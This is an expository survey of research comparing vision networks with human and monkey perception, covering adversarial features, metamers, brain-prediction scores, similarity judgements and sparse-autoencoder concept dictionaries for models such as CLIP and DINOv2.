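*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces a set of replies published in the online journal *Distill* in August 2019. One possibility was that the altered pictures contained faint traces of visible features. If an alteration towards "dog" adds a barely perceptible ear, a network might learn about ears from it. *Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) found that such leakage could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy achieved with random target labels. Leakage is a much weaker explanation for the results when target labels follow a fixed rule, because the strong visible features then consistently point to the wrong label and would outweigh any traces of the right one.

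Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples don't use predictive features. He constructed alterations that mislead one network but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on the altered pictures does not learn to classify ordinary ones. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, and claim only that non-robust features are one source of the vulnerability. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, and calls the examples that don't use predictive features "adversarial bugs", or blind spots specific to one set of weights.

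It was less clear what the invisible features consist of. Goh's second reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), describes two candidates. An ensemble combines many weak cues into a useful one, like the 1,000 pixels in the cat example. A containment mixes a robust feature, such as ear shape, with a fragile pattern that has no predictive value. An attacker could reverse a containment by changing the fragile pattern. Ilyas and colleagues say their results rule out containments as the explanation, because a network that learned the fragile pattern would fail on ordinary photographs.

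*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features are closer to human ones than they look. They may respond to small, highly predictive pieces of visible features, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, which an attacker could change without affecting the rest of the animal. The network would then be using parts of the face, but on a smaller scale and with more sensitivity than people do. The features could instead be patterns in the data set unrelated to anything visible about the animal, which would be much stranger. The results from the mislabelled pictures fit both explanations, because either kind of pattern would help a network classify ordinary photographs.

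The usefulness of non-robust features may also depend on the task. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if these features were as useful as natural ones, networks that learn without labels should also be able to build good representations from them. It finds that they are much less useful to such networks, so they seem more like shortcuts for predicting labels than general knowledge about objects.

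### Alien sight or lens flare

Buckner takes the experiment to show that these features are more than noise, but denies that this makes them real properties of the things in the picture. He argues that the debate has overlooked artefacts, which are by-products of the way a signal is processed and can also be predictive. For example, a viewer can use the lens flare in a photograph to work out where the light source was and how bright it was, but the coloured discs were not in the scene, and their look depends on the lens as much as on the light. Buckner also describes a cycling route where sunlight flickering through the trees reliably gave him a visual migraine. The jagged pattern in his vision predicted that forest perfectly, but it was not a feature of the forest.

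A network might detect something real that human eyes miss, so a feature isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and may see strong contrasts in plumage that looks dull to people.

Buckner proposes three ways to tell the cases apart. Researchers could catalogue the features and trace which design choices produce each kind. They could also check whether very different methods find the same feature, which would make it less likely to be an artefact of one method. Finally, they could intervene, just as medicine for the migraine would remove the jagged pattern and leave the forest unchanged. Transfer between networks is some evidence of the second kind, but those networks all learned from labelled photographs by similar methods. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* makes a stricter comparison by changing the learning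 task, and its result is evidence against alien sight, at least for many of these features.

Whether the features are real matters a lot to a scientist who wants to use a network to make discoveries. It matters less for comparing networks with people, because a network that recognises dogs by a real property that people cannot see still recognises them differently from people.

Human and machine perception do overlap somewhat, however. Buckner cites an experiment in which altered pictures misled people who saw them only briefly. In another, Zhou and Firestone showed people nonsense images that networks classify confidently, and people guessed the networks' labels well above chance. They suggest that people and networks agree on what such an image looks like, but that the networks cannot distinguish what something looks like from what it is.

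### Different pictures, same response

Metamers are the reverse of adversarial examples, which look the same as their originals to people but produce different responses in the network. A metamer for a network is a picture that produces the same activations in a chosen layer as another picture but may look nothing like it to people. The term comes from research on colour, where two lights with different mixtures of wavelengths can look identical.

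Even the four-pixel edge detector has metamers. It gives 1.6 when both left pixels are 0.9 and both right pixels are 0.1, and also when the left pixels are 1.0 and 0.8 and the right pixels are 0.2 and 0.0. Later layers that depend on this unit alone therefore cannot distinguish the two blocks. Any classifier has to discard some differences, such as those in a Samoyed's pose, and metamers test whether a network discards the same differences as people.

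Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, applied the idea to networks for vision and hearing. To make a metamer of a bear, they started from noise and adjusted the pixels until the activations in one layer matched those for a photograph of a bear. In a network where information only moves from earlier layers to later ones, every later layer also responds the same way, so the network gives the same label. They then asked people what the picture showed. People could often recognise metamers made from early layers, but they could see no bear in many of those made from late layers, which the network still classed as bears.

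A late layer of such a network therefore keeps too little of the picture, or the wrong parts of it, for a person to recognise the animal. Training networks to resist adversarial examples made their metamers more recognisable, but people still recognised them less often than the networks did. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people couldn't recognise, which suggests that each network ignores some differences between images that other networks detect and that the task doesn't require it to ignore.

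Metamers share a limitation with feature visualizations. The search for either can produce images unlike any photograph, and a network trained only to tell photographs apart never had to learn to reject such images. The experiment shows that the network's criteria for a bear are much looser than a person's, but it does not show that the network confuses bears with other things in ordinary photographs.

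The mismatch may also differ between levels of processing. *MAME* (2026), which uses people's responses to guide the search for metamers, found that people and models agree well on high-level features but differ in low-level processing. This is surprising, since the design of early convolutional layers was based on research on the visual cortex. One explanation in the paper is that the first filters of ResNet-50 cover only 7 by 7 pixels and so miss coarse patterns.

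### When better classifiers stopped being better models of the brain

Comparisons with brains at first seemed to favour a close resemblance. About a year after AlexNet, Daniel Yamins and others reported that units in networks trained to recognise objects respond to pictures much as neurons do in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area. The usual method shows the same pictures to both and models each neuron's response as a weighted sum of the network's activations:

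$$\hat r(x) = \sum_i w_i\, a_i(x)$$

Here $a_i(x)$ is the activation of unit $i$ on picture $x$, and $\hat r(x)$ is the predicted response. Researchers fit the weights $w_i$ on some of the pictures and test the prediction on others. The score is the share of the variation in the neuron's responses that the prediction explains.

For several years, networks that classified images more accurately also predicted neurons' responses better. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that this relationship has reversed. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of models of the visual system, the best scores rose with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 70%, when networks explained roughly half of the variation in neurons' responses. As accuracy rose further, the scores fell.

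Networks on Brain-Score come from many contributors and may differ in unrecorded ways, so Linsley and colleagues repeated the comparison with hundreds of networks from one public library. They used a version of ImageNet that allows for several objects in one picture, on which other researchers had carefully measured human accuracy. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. EVA-02, a 2023 network that was more accurate than people, predicted the responses of the monkeys' neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019. Higher accuracy and more training data went with better predictions among the less accurate networks, but size, design and training data all failed to explain the differences in prediction among the more accurate ones.

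Linsley and colleagues suspect that newer networks have learned visual strategies that biological systems can't easily use. They tested this with ClickMe, an online game in which people highlight the regions of a picture that would help a virtual student recognise the object. For each network, they calculated how strongly each pixel affected the answer and correlated this map with the human one. A ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples matched the human maps best, capturing about half of their variation. More accurate networks matched them much less closely and relied more on features such as background textures.

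Part of that ResNet's lead may come from the method. The maps show the effect of tiny pixel changes, and Ilyas and colleagues note that robustly trained networks give more meaningful-looking maps of this kind. A network could respond to the same object as a person and still have a noisy map because it also responds to patterns people can't see. But that sensitivity is still a difference from people, and the fall in neural prediction doesn't depend on the maps.

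Training can shrink the gap between the features that networks use and those that people use. When Linsley and colleagues trained networks to match human maps of which parts of an image matter, the networks also predicted the activity of monkeys' neurons better and responded to adversarial changes more like people do. Networks can evidently reach high accuracy with several strategies, and ordinary training does little to favor the human one.

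Networks may be getting worse at predicting neurons' responses, or they may only have stopped improving. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, cites work by Gokce and Schrimpf in which more training data kept making networks' behaviour more like people's, while their match to neurons levelled off. Either way, networks have come to classify more like people without getting better at predicting neurons.

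### Predicting brains from texture

Because the weights are fitted, a good score does not necessarily mean that a network and the brain use the same features. A fur detector could predict a neuron that responds to the shape of dogs, because fur and dog shapes appear together in ordinary photographs. Fitting can also let very different networks score equally well. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well* (2021) compared nine designs and found that they all performed equally well after training and fitting.

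Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, looked for such an explanation. They recorded 57 people's brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Each person saw 200 photographs in three versions: the original, the object without its background, and a synthetic texture with the same local patterns but no recognisable object. Each version appeared 20 times, for a tenth of a second each time. For every pair of pictures, the researchers measured how much the brain's responses differed and how much a network's activations differed. They then tested how well the network differences predicted the brain differences.

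When people viewed the original photographs, activations computed from the textures, which no longer contained the object, predicted their responses almost as well as activations computed from the originals. The match between people and networks was closest when both were given textures, and this held for all five network designs, including a vision transformer.

A preprint from August 2026, *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment*, makes the same claim in its title. It starts by observing that making networks better at recognising objects doesn't reliably make them better at predicting neural responses, as we would expect if the prediction depended on texture. Jagadeesh and Gardner's findings on scrambled pictures and the human brain also support this claim.

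However, EEG may favour this result. *Scene segmentation processes drive EEG-DCNN alignment* (2025) analysed 82,160 EEG trials with 20 networks and concluded that the signal mainly reflects early processing that divides a scene into regions, and much less the recognition of objects. If so, a network could predict EEG well through textures even if it went on to recognise objects in the same way as people. Even if people and networks both rely on texture, they may not rely on the same textures. In *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026) compared how networks represent textures with how people perceive them, and reported a mismatch.

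### Which one is the odd one out?

Researchers can also compare which things people and networks treat as alike. In a common test, a person sees three pictures and picks the one that doesn't belong. For a network, a program finds the two pictures with the most similar activations and counts the third as the odd one out.

Two judges can represent the same properties and still disagree about which of three pictures is the odd one out, because they weight the properties differently. Suppose the pictures show an orange, a basketball and a banana. The orange and basketball share only the property of being round and orange-coloured, which has weight $v$, so their similarity is $v$. The orange and banana share only the property of being food, which has weight $s$, so their similarity is $s$. The basketball and banana share neither property, so their similarity is 0. A judge with $v = 1$ and $s =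 2$ picks the basketball as the odd one out, while a judge with $v = 2$ and $s = 1$ picks the banana.

In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner and colleagues (2025) reduced people's choices and a network's choices to a small number of properties, or dimensions, and compared them. The network had both visual dimensions and dimensions of meaning, but the visual ones dominated, while people relied more on meaning. The network's dimensions looked easy to interpret on their own, and only the direct comparison showed how differently people and the network used similar-looking dimensions. Naming a feature from the pictures that activate it most can therefore mislead researchers.

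In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2022) found that a network's size and design made little difference to how closely its similarity judgements matched people's, whereas its training data and training task mattered more. To improve the match, Lukas Muttenthaler and others in 2025 fitted a model to people's similarity judgements, used it to generate judgements for many more pictures, and trained existing vision networks on the result. The networks then agreed better with people, both on fine distinctions and on broad ones such as animal versus object, and did better on several other tasks. These networks can therefore learn to group things more as people do, though training on pictures and labels alone doesn't seem to teach them to.

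### Do different minds arrive at the same concepts?

The natural abstraction hypothesis, named by the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth, predicts much more agreement than this. It holds that many different kinds of mind learning about the same world will arrive at largely the same concepts, because the world itself makes some summaries useful. For example, any system that predicts events across the street from a dog would do well to keep track of the dog's size, location and species, and to ignore the position of each hair, which makes no difference at that distance. If the hypothesis is right, researchers can expect to find familiar concepts inside neural networks.

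Its supporters can point to the curve detectors that Olah and colleagues found in several networks, and to the match between networks and brains. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola, makes the closely related claim that networks trained on different data and tasks are converging on a shared model of reality. As evidence from vision, it cites the results of Yamins and others, and studies in which networks agreed with people about which pictures look alike without being trained to. It suggests that brains and networks converge because they face similar tasks and data.

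Two later studies looked directly for the features that networks share. In *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2025) examined more than 200,000 dimensions from varied networks and found some that recur in all of them, from simple image statistics to dimensions with meaning. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Hebart (2026) reports that, across 162 networks, dimensions that recurred in many networks were easier to interpret and depended more on concepts than those found in only a few. Networks with more of the recurring dimensions also predicted monkeys' neurons and people's similarity judgements better. This is what we would expect from the hypothesis, and it is better evidence than a single overall score because it shows which features the networks share.

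Critics mostly accept a shared core and deny that it is the whole of what networks learn. Mineault points out that networks still leave about half of the variation in high-level visual neurons unexplained, after ten years with little improvement. He also describes work by Muzellec and Kar (2026), who reversed the usual test and predicted the network's units from the monkey's neurons. If both contained the same information, the two directions should work about equally well. Predicting the network from the brain was harder, which suggests that networks represent things that the recorded neurons do not. Networks trained to resist adversarial examples were easier to predict from the brain, so some of the surplus may consist of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. (Recordings cover only a small sample of neurons, so some of the surplus could also be present elsewhere in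 the brain.)

A network can share a few dimensions with the brain, have many more of its own, and still appear to match the brain closely. Mineault explains that this is because the methods that find shared dimensions give most weight to those that vary most. Suppose a network shares 10 dimensions with the brain, each with a variance of 9, and has 100 of its own, each with a variance of 0.1. The shared dimensions account for 90% of the total variance, although they are only 10 of the 110 dimensions. A measure weighted by variance would show near-complete agreement, but an attacker could still use the other 100 dimensions to make the network classify a panda as a gibbon.

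Transfer between networks also poses a problem for the hypothesis, because networks with different designs learn many of the same non-robust features, which people do not use. Features shared among networks are therefore not necessarily shared with people, especially when the networks learn from similar photographs and labels.

Other critics object to the measurements. Bowers (2022) argues that claims of similarity ignore most of what psychologists know about human vision, and that current networks explain almost none of those findings. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, 2026) reports that models with nearly equal scores for a brain region can differ sharply once researchers also compare how each model relates to the other regions. On this view, good prediction may be enough to make a network useful, but a claim that it computes as the brain does needs more evidence.

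The hypothesis may also hold for some concepts and not for others. Wang (2026), in *Visual Categorization*, discusses experiments in which monkeys learned a rule for sorting pictures and then had to apply it to new ones. They succeeded with many categories, including animate and inanimate things, but failed with categories defined by human culture. Their results were more like those of networks trained only on images than those of people. Sight may be enough to learn "animal", and perhaps "eye" or "ear", while other human categories depend on experience that neither the monkeys nor the networks have had.

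## Concept dictionaries for recent vision models

The experiment with a rotated layer of AlexNet showed that a network can represent a feature even when no single unit corresponds to it. Many researchers therefore now look for directions, which are fixed proportions between the activations of many units.

### Directions that people choose

In 2018, Been Kim and others introduced concept activation vectors, which represent concepts that a person chooses. To find a direction for "striped", a researcher collects pictures with and without stripes, and fits a simple classifier that separates the two groups by their activations in one layer. The direction from the group without stripes to the group with stripes represents the concept. The researcher then calculates how much the score for "zebra" would rise if the activations moved slightly in that direction.

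In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) object that a correlation between activations and a human concept doesn't show that the concept drives the network's answer. That seems a little harsh, since the last step measures an effect on the score. A more serious problem is that the direction may include anything else that separates the two groups of pictures, such as the grassland behind the zebras. Researchers also find only the concepts they thought to look for.

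CRAFT, which Thomas Fel, Thomas Serre and others presented in 2023, finds concepts without such a list. It breaks a network's activations on pictures of one class into a few recurring patterns, marks where each one occurs, and ranks them by how much they contribute to the network's answer. In an interview for Brown University's *New tool explains how AI ‘sees’ images*, Serre says that the concepts for the tench, a freshwater fish, include fins, heads, tails and eyeballs, and that the torso accounts for 60% of the total contribution. They also include the face of a white man, because many online photographs of tench show an angler holding one.

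People have words for all of these, so they are human-like in the modest sense. But people who know what a fish is don't count the angler as part of it. Training only on labels doesn't teach a classifier to exclude him, because his face helps to predict "tench".

CRAFT also gave a possible reason why a network had labelled an astronaut "shovel". An ordinary heat map showed only that the network relied on the middle of the picture. CRAFT identified the two main concepts there as dirt, which is common in photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear when shovelling snow. One could test this explanation by changing the astronaut's trousers or the ground in the picture and checking whether the label changes.

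### More features than units

Superposition, which Olah and colleagues used to explain the car feature among InceptionV1's dog detectors, makes feature directions harder to find. A layer with 768 units can have at most 768 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can have vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. Using that many causes some interference between features. *Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists three conditions for this account: there are many more directions than units, the directions are nearly perpendicular, and only a few features are active at once.

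The smallest example has two units and three features. Activations can be negative here, as they can between the layers of a transformer. The three directions are as far apart as they can be in two dimensions:

- ear: (1, 0)
- wheel: (−0.5, 0.87)
- grass: (−0.5, −0.87)

An ear of strength 0.8 gives the activations (0.8, 0). We can check for a feature by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. This gives 0.8 for the ear and −0.4 for both the wheel and the grass. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the ear.

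If the same patch also contains a wheel of strength 0.6, the activations are (0.5, 0.52). The check now gives 0.5 for the ear and 0.2 for the wheel, both too low because the two features partly cancel each other.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

In a real network, nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns them from the activations of the first, which stays unchanged. It processes the activations $x$ of one image patch in three steps:

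$$h = W_{enc}(x - b) + c, \qquad f = \max(0,\, h), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec}\,f + b$$

The first step computes a score for every feature in the dictionary, which may have tens of thousands. The second sets negative scores to zero. The third rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions, each multiplied by its entry in $f$. The directions are the columns of $W_{dec}$, and $b$ and $c$ are constants. Training adjusts all of these numbers to minimise

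$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises large entries. In the example with two units, the entries (0.8, 0, 0) and (1.0, 0.2, 0.2) both rebuild (0.8, 0) exactly, because equal amounts of the three directions cancel out. The entries sum to 0.8 in the first case and 1.4 in the second, so the penalty is smaller for the first, which uses a single feature. A common variant, Top-K, needs no penalty because it keeps only the $K$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero.

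Neither term rewards a direction for matching a human concept, so researchers have to check afterwards whether it does. InceptionV1 was a good place to check because researchers could already guess, from the gaps between its known curve detectors, which detectors were missing. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* reports directions that fill some of these gaps, which is encouraging evidence.

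### Changing one feature and checking the answer

Researchers usually name a dictionary feature by looking at the pictures that activate it most. This can mislead them, as it can with single units, so Stevens and colleagues treat the name as a hypothesis and test it by editing the feature.

1. Compute the entries $f$ for every patch and rebuild the activations.
2. Record the error, which is the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to rebuild.
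3. Change the entry of the chosen feature.
4. Rebuild the activations with the changed entry.
5. Add the recorded error back.
6. Run the rest of the network and compare its output with the original output.

Since the error returns unchanged, the whole procedure amounts to

$$x' = x + (f'_i - f_i)\,d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the feature's direction, $f_i$ its old entry and $f'_i$ its new one. Everything the dictionary misses stays as it was.

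Stevens and colleagues trained a dictionary of 24,576 features on a late layer of CLIP's vision transformer. They selected the wing in a photograph of a blue jay and found a feature that responds most strongly to pictures of blue feathers. When they reduced this feature, a bird classifier built on CLIP changed its answer from blue jay to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without blue plumage. They also edited features in DINOv2, using a small classifier to label each patch of a scene. When they suppressed a sand feature in every patch, the classifier relabeled the sandy areas as "earth, ground" and "water", while the labels elsewhere hardly changed.

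Unlike a collection of top pictures, the edit changes one thing inside the network while leaving the photograph the same. The new answer also suggests that the feature doesn't respond to perching birds in general, because removing it changed the answer to a bird that differs from a blue jay mainly in colour. However, these are individual examples that the researchers found with an interactive tool, so they don't show how often such edits work.

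An edit can also remove less of a feature than it seems to. In the patch with an ear and a wheel, the ear's entry was 0.5. Setting it to zero changes the activations from (0.5, 0.52) to (0, 0.52). The wheel alone would give (−0.3, 0.52), so 0.3 of the ear's original 0.8 remains.

### A blank picture with one feature added

Editing can also help to name a feature. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) used systems that join a vision network to a language model. They gave the vision network a plain white picture, added one feature's direction to every patch, and had the language model describe the result. Because the picture was blank, objects that tend to appear together in photographs could not mislead the description.

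The language model described one feature from its top pictures as a bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms. With the blank picture, it described the same feature as thin, intertwining branches with small, dark berries. The researchers then examined the 300 features for which the two methods differed most by one measure. For one of the two systems, descriptions based on top pictures mistook a background feature for an animal in 125 cases when heat maps marked the active regions, but in only 19 when everything outside those regions was covered. These aren't general error rates, because the researchers chose features on which the methods disagreed, but they do show that how people present top pictures can affect what a feature seems to be.

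Ferrando and colleagues tested each description by having an image generator draw it and checking whether the feature responded more to the drawing than to a random photograph. For the vision network of Gemma 3, descriptions from blank pictures passed this test 68% of the time, compared with 79% for descriptions from top pictures with heat maps. Adding the feature's direction while showing the top pictures raised the rate to 84%, so the two sources of evidence seem to complement each other.

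### Aircraft parts that no single edit could remove

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a ConvNeXt that, unlike CLIP and DINOv2, learned from class labels. It recognises 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. Sharma trained a dictionary of 8,192 features on the network's last layer before the final averaging, and picked eight that looked interpretable, including features for landing gear, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

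None of the eight features responded to one part alone. The feature for rear landing gear sometimes responded to the area around the engines, and its 50 strongest patches all came from Boeing 737s, so it is unclear whether it detects landing gear or 737s.

Sharma then compared two ways of removing a feature, using the pictures that activated it most. The first was to blur the part of the picture where the feature responded, a 3-by-3 block of the 7-by-7 grid of positions. The second was to set the feature's entry to zero at all 49 positions. The margin in the table is the score for the correct family minus the highest score for any other family.

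| Change | Answers that changed | Average fall in the margin |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the block around the feature | 22.0% | 4.91 |
| Blur a random block | 4.5% | 1.11 |
| Switch off the feature everywhere | 0% | 0.11 |
| Switch off a random feature everywhere | 0% | 0.00 |

The blurred blocks clearly mattered to the classifier, though part of the difference from the random blocks may arise because a random block can contain mostly sky. But switching off the feature barely affected the score, even though the researcher had chosen the features for their clear appearance.

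Sharma's explanation is that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. Blurring the landing gear weakens every feature that responds to anything in that region, while the edit removes only one. Most of the part filters in AlexNet likewise had no clear effect when researchers switched them off one at a time. The blue jay may have been an unusually easy case, because the classifier had a close alternative that differed mainly in one feature. For future work, Sharma proposes switching off groups of related features, which would be a fairer test of whether the classifier relies on a part.

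### A crash in a photograph and in a cartoon

Stevens and colleagues also compared the dictionaries of CLIP and DINOv2. One CLIP feature responded to car accidents, crashed planes and cartoons of crashes. Another responded to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern at Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. The DINOv2 feature closest to this second one also responded to the Brazilian pictures, but the ImageNet photographs that activated it most showed lamps.

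They attribute the difference to language. A caption can use the word "crash" for both a photograph and a cartoon, whereas DINOv2 learned only from pictures. This explanation is plausible, but the two models also learned from different pictures, which could also explain the difference. The evidence that DINOv2 lacks such features is even weaker, because a feature missing from one dictionary might appear in another dictionary of the same network.

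Single units in CLIP can be just as abstract. In 2021, Gabriel Goh and others at OpenAI described what they called multimodal neurons in a convolutional version of CLIP. One responded to photographs of someone dressed as Spider-Man, drawings of the character, and the written word "spider". People also connect a thing with its picture and its name, so this is one of the most human-like features found in a vision network.

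When researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. A person would read the label and still see an apple. If the same features respond to an object and to its written name, later steps in the network may be unable to distinguish the two. A feature can therefore correspond closely to a human concept while the network uses it differently from how people do.

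Later models still make this error. In 2025, Justus Westerhoff and others published *SCAM*, a collection of 1,162 photographs of objects with misleading words attached. The words made many vision-language models considerably less accurate, including recent ones that pass the picture on to a large language model. Those with larger language models were less affected. Also in 2025, Lorenz Hufe and others traced the effect in CLIP to particular attention heads that pass on information about written text. Switching these heads off made CLIP much more resistant to the words, with little other effect on its accuracy.

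### What DINOv2's dictionary contains

Fel and colleagues made a much larger dictionary for DINOv2, with 32,000 features, at most about eight of which are active in a typical image patch. The dictionary accounts for more than 88% of the variation in DINOv2's activations on ImageNet photographs. They then asked which features matter for which task. For classification, they placed a linear classifier on top of DINOv2 and multiplied each feature's average activation by the classifier's weight for that feature's direction. A feature with an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 for "rabbit" adds 1.0 to the average rabbit score.

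For several classes, including rabbit, fox and cat, the three most important features included what Fel and colleagues call an "Elsewhere" concept. It responds in most of the picture except on the animal, but stops responding when the animal is removed, so it isn't a background detector. They describe it as a kind of negation, meaning that the object is in the picture but not in the patch where the feature responds.

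People have no ordinary word for such a feature, and a heat map of it would wrongly suggest that the network recognises rabbits by the grass around them. It is less clear whether the feature amounts to negation, because background patches could simply contain information about the rabbit's presence, passed to them through self-attention. Either way, the classifier uses something besides the animal's visible parts.

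Other tasks draw on different features. For marking out the objects in a scene, the 50 most important features all responded along the edges of objects. The features for estimating distance fell into three main groups, which responded to converging lines, shadows, and changes between fine and coarse detail. People use similar cues to judge depth in a flat picture. Hundreds of features were active only in DINOv2's registers, which are extra lists of numbers that belong to no patch. The ones the researchers inspected responded to properties of the whole picture, such as its lighting or motion blur.

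### Scores that disagree

Nobody can check 32,000 features by eye, so researchers use scores to judge a dictionary. The easiest thing to measure is how accurately it rebuilds the activations, but Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, found that this says little about whether people can understand the features. They trained 27 dictionaries, using three types of sparse autoencoder, three vision models and three collections of photographs. To score each feature, they adapted a method from research on language models:

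1. A captioning model describes each square of a 4-by-4 grid laid over the picture.
2. A language model sees the captions and the feature's activations for five pictures that strongly activate it, and guesses what it responds to.
3. From this guess and the captions alone, the language model predicts the activations for ten more pictures, five that strongly activate the feature and five random ones.
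4. The feature's score is the correlation between the predicted and the true activations.

All 27 dictionaries rebuilt the activations well, accounting for 89% to 99% of the variation, but their average interpretability scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. These scores did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including a popular one based on how similar a feature's top pictures are. Most of the other measures did not correlate strongly with one another either. The sparser dictionaries had directions that overlapped more, although theory predicts that sparse dictionaries have nearly perpendicular directions. This may largely reflect differences between the three types of autoencoder. The basic type was not very sparse, with about half of all features active on average.

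Chiaburu and colleagues checked their score by giving 16 people a similar task. Across 14 pictures, the people's scores and the language model's had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). The study covered only two features, which responded to branches and water, so it is weak evidence for a score that the researchers then applied to thousands of features. A low score might also result from the captions, which leave out much of what is in a picture. The disagreement among the measures doesn't depend on the user study, though, and they cannot all be good measures of interpretability if they rank the dictionaries so differently.

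### Trained dictionaries against random ones

A useful score should at least distinguish a trained dictionary from a random one. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) tested several scores on trained dictionaries, an untrained one and random activations. The score based on the similarity of top pictures hardly differed between them. Another, which compares how the dictionary and the original activations group the pictures, was higher for the untrained dictionary than for the trained ones. This may be because random combinations of CLIP's activations preserve which pictures CLIP treats as alike.

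Klotz and colleagues instead compared features with attributes that people had marked in photographs, such as the pattern on a bird's belly. Because a dictionary may split one attribute over several features, they allowed combinations of up to three features. Suppose 60 photographs show a striped belly. One feature is active in 40 photographs, 30 of them striped, so its precision is 0.75 and its recall is 0.5. A second feature is active in 20 others, 18 of them striped. Together the two features are active in 60 photographs, 48 of them striped, so their combined precision and recall are both 0.8, higher than the first feature's alone.

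Another test checked whether the matched features respond to the attribute itself. An image generator edited photographs to change only one attribute, such as making a solid belly striped, or to remove one kind of object from a scene. After the belly edit, the features for "striped" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. Trained dictionaries passed this test to varying degrees, while the untrained dictionary and the random activations scored close to zero.

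The dictionaries therefore contain something produced by training. But they fell well short of simple classifiers trained on the same activations using the annotations, so the network contains information about belly patterns that the dictionary only partly isolates. Larger dictionaries did not always help. For one type of autoencoder, the match with bird attributes kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited pictures peaked early and then dropped sharply. A larger dictionary is more likely to contain a feature that matches an attribute by coincidence.

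### A second dictionary of the same network

If dictionary features belong to the network, a second dictionary trained from different random starting numbers should contain the same ones. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five dictionaries for each of several network layers and paired each feature with the one in another dictionary whose direction was most similar, using every feature only once. Li then removed the two features separately and compared how the network's output changed. If $\delta$ is the change from removing the first feature and $\delta'$ the change from removing its partner, the mismatch is

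$$\epsilon = \frac{\sum \lVert \delta' - \delta \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert \delta \rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of pictures, and a pair passes if $\epsilon$ is at most 0.25. A partner whose removal has exactly half the effect, in the same direction, barely passes.

| Model and layer | Features per dictionary | Pairs that pass | Features that pass with all four other dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
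| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 12% | 50 of 640 |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 41% | 211 of 640 |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 70% | 368 of 640 |

No pair passed when the second dictionary had random directions or when Li shuffled the partners, so the agreement is real. But in the middle of DINOv2, most features from one dictionary had no partner with the same effect. Even features with similar directions could have different effects, because they were active on different parts of the picture.

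One dictionary might also split a feature that the other keeps whole. Li tested this by matching a feature to a combination of features instead of a single partner, but few additional pairs passed. In layer 11 of DINOv2, dictionaries twice as large as those in the table reached only 41%. Together with Klotz and colleagues' results, this suggests that a larger dictionary can contain more features that are products of its training and fewer that another researcher would also find.

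An edit may therefore clearly change the output even though the edited feature comes from only one of several ways to divide up the activations. The blue jay experiment shows that CLIP's activations contain information about blue plumage that affects the answer, but not that CLIP has a separate feature for that information.

### Regions instead of directions

Sparse autoencoders rest on the assumption that a concept is a direction. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) instead define a concept as a set of pictures, pointing out that researchers interpret a feature by the set of pictures that activate it. Finding the feature for a concept is then a different task from naming a feature, because a feature that responds to every tiger could also respond to cars. Whether such a feature counts as polysemantic depends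 on human vocabulary, since the pictures that activate it may share something that people have no word for.

Zhang and colleagues also prove a limit on what features of the basic type can single out. Each such feature divides the space of activations with a flat boundary. Requiring several features to be active together can select an enclosed region, but never one with a hole in it. If the activations for Samoyeds are surrounded by those for other dogs, no such combination can pick out every dog except the Samoyeds.

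Fel and colleagues have a related doubt, based on the directions in their own dictionary. During training, these became more alike than random directions, although under the theory of superposition they should spread out. Some pairs pointed in opposite directions and stood for opposites, such as white and black shirts. Three features, for the left, right and bottom of the picture, were active in every picture.

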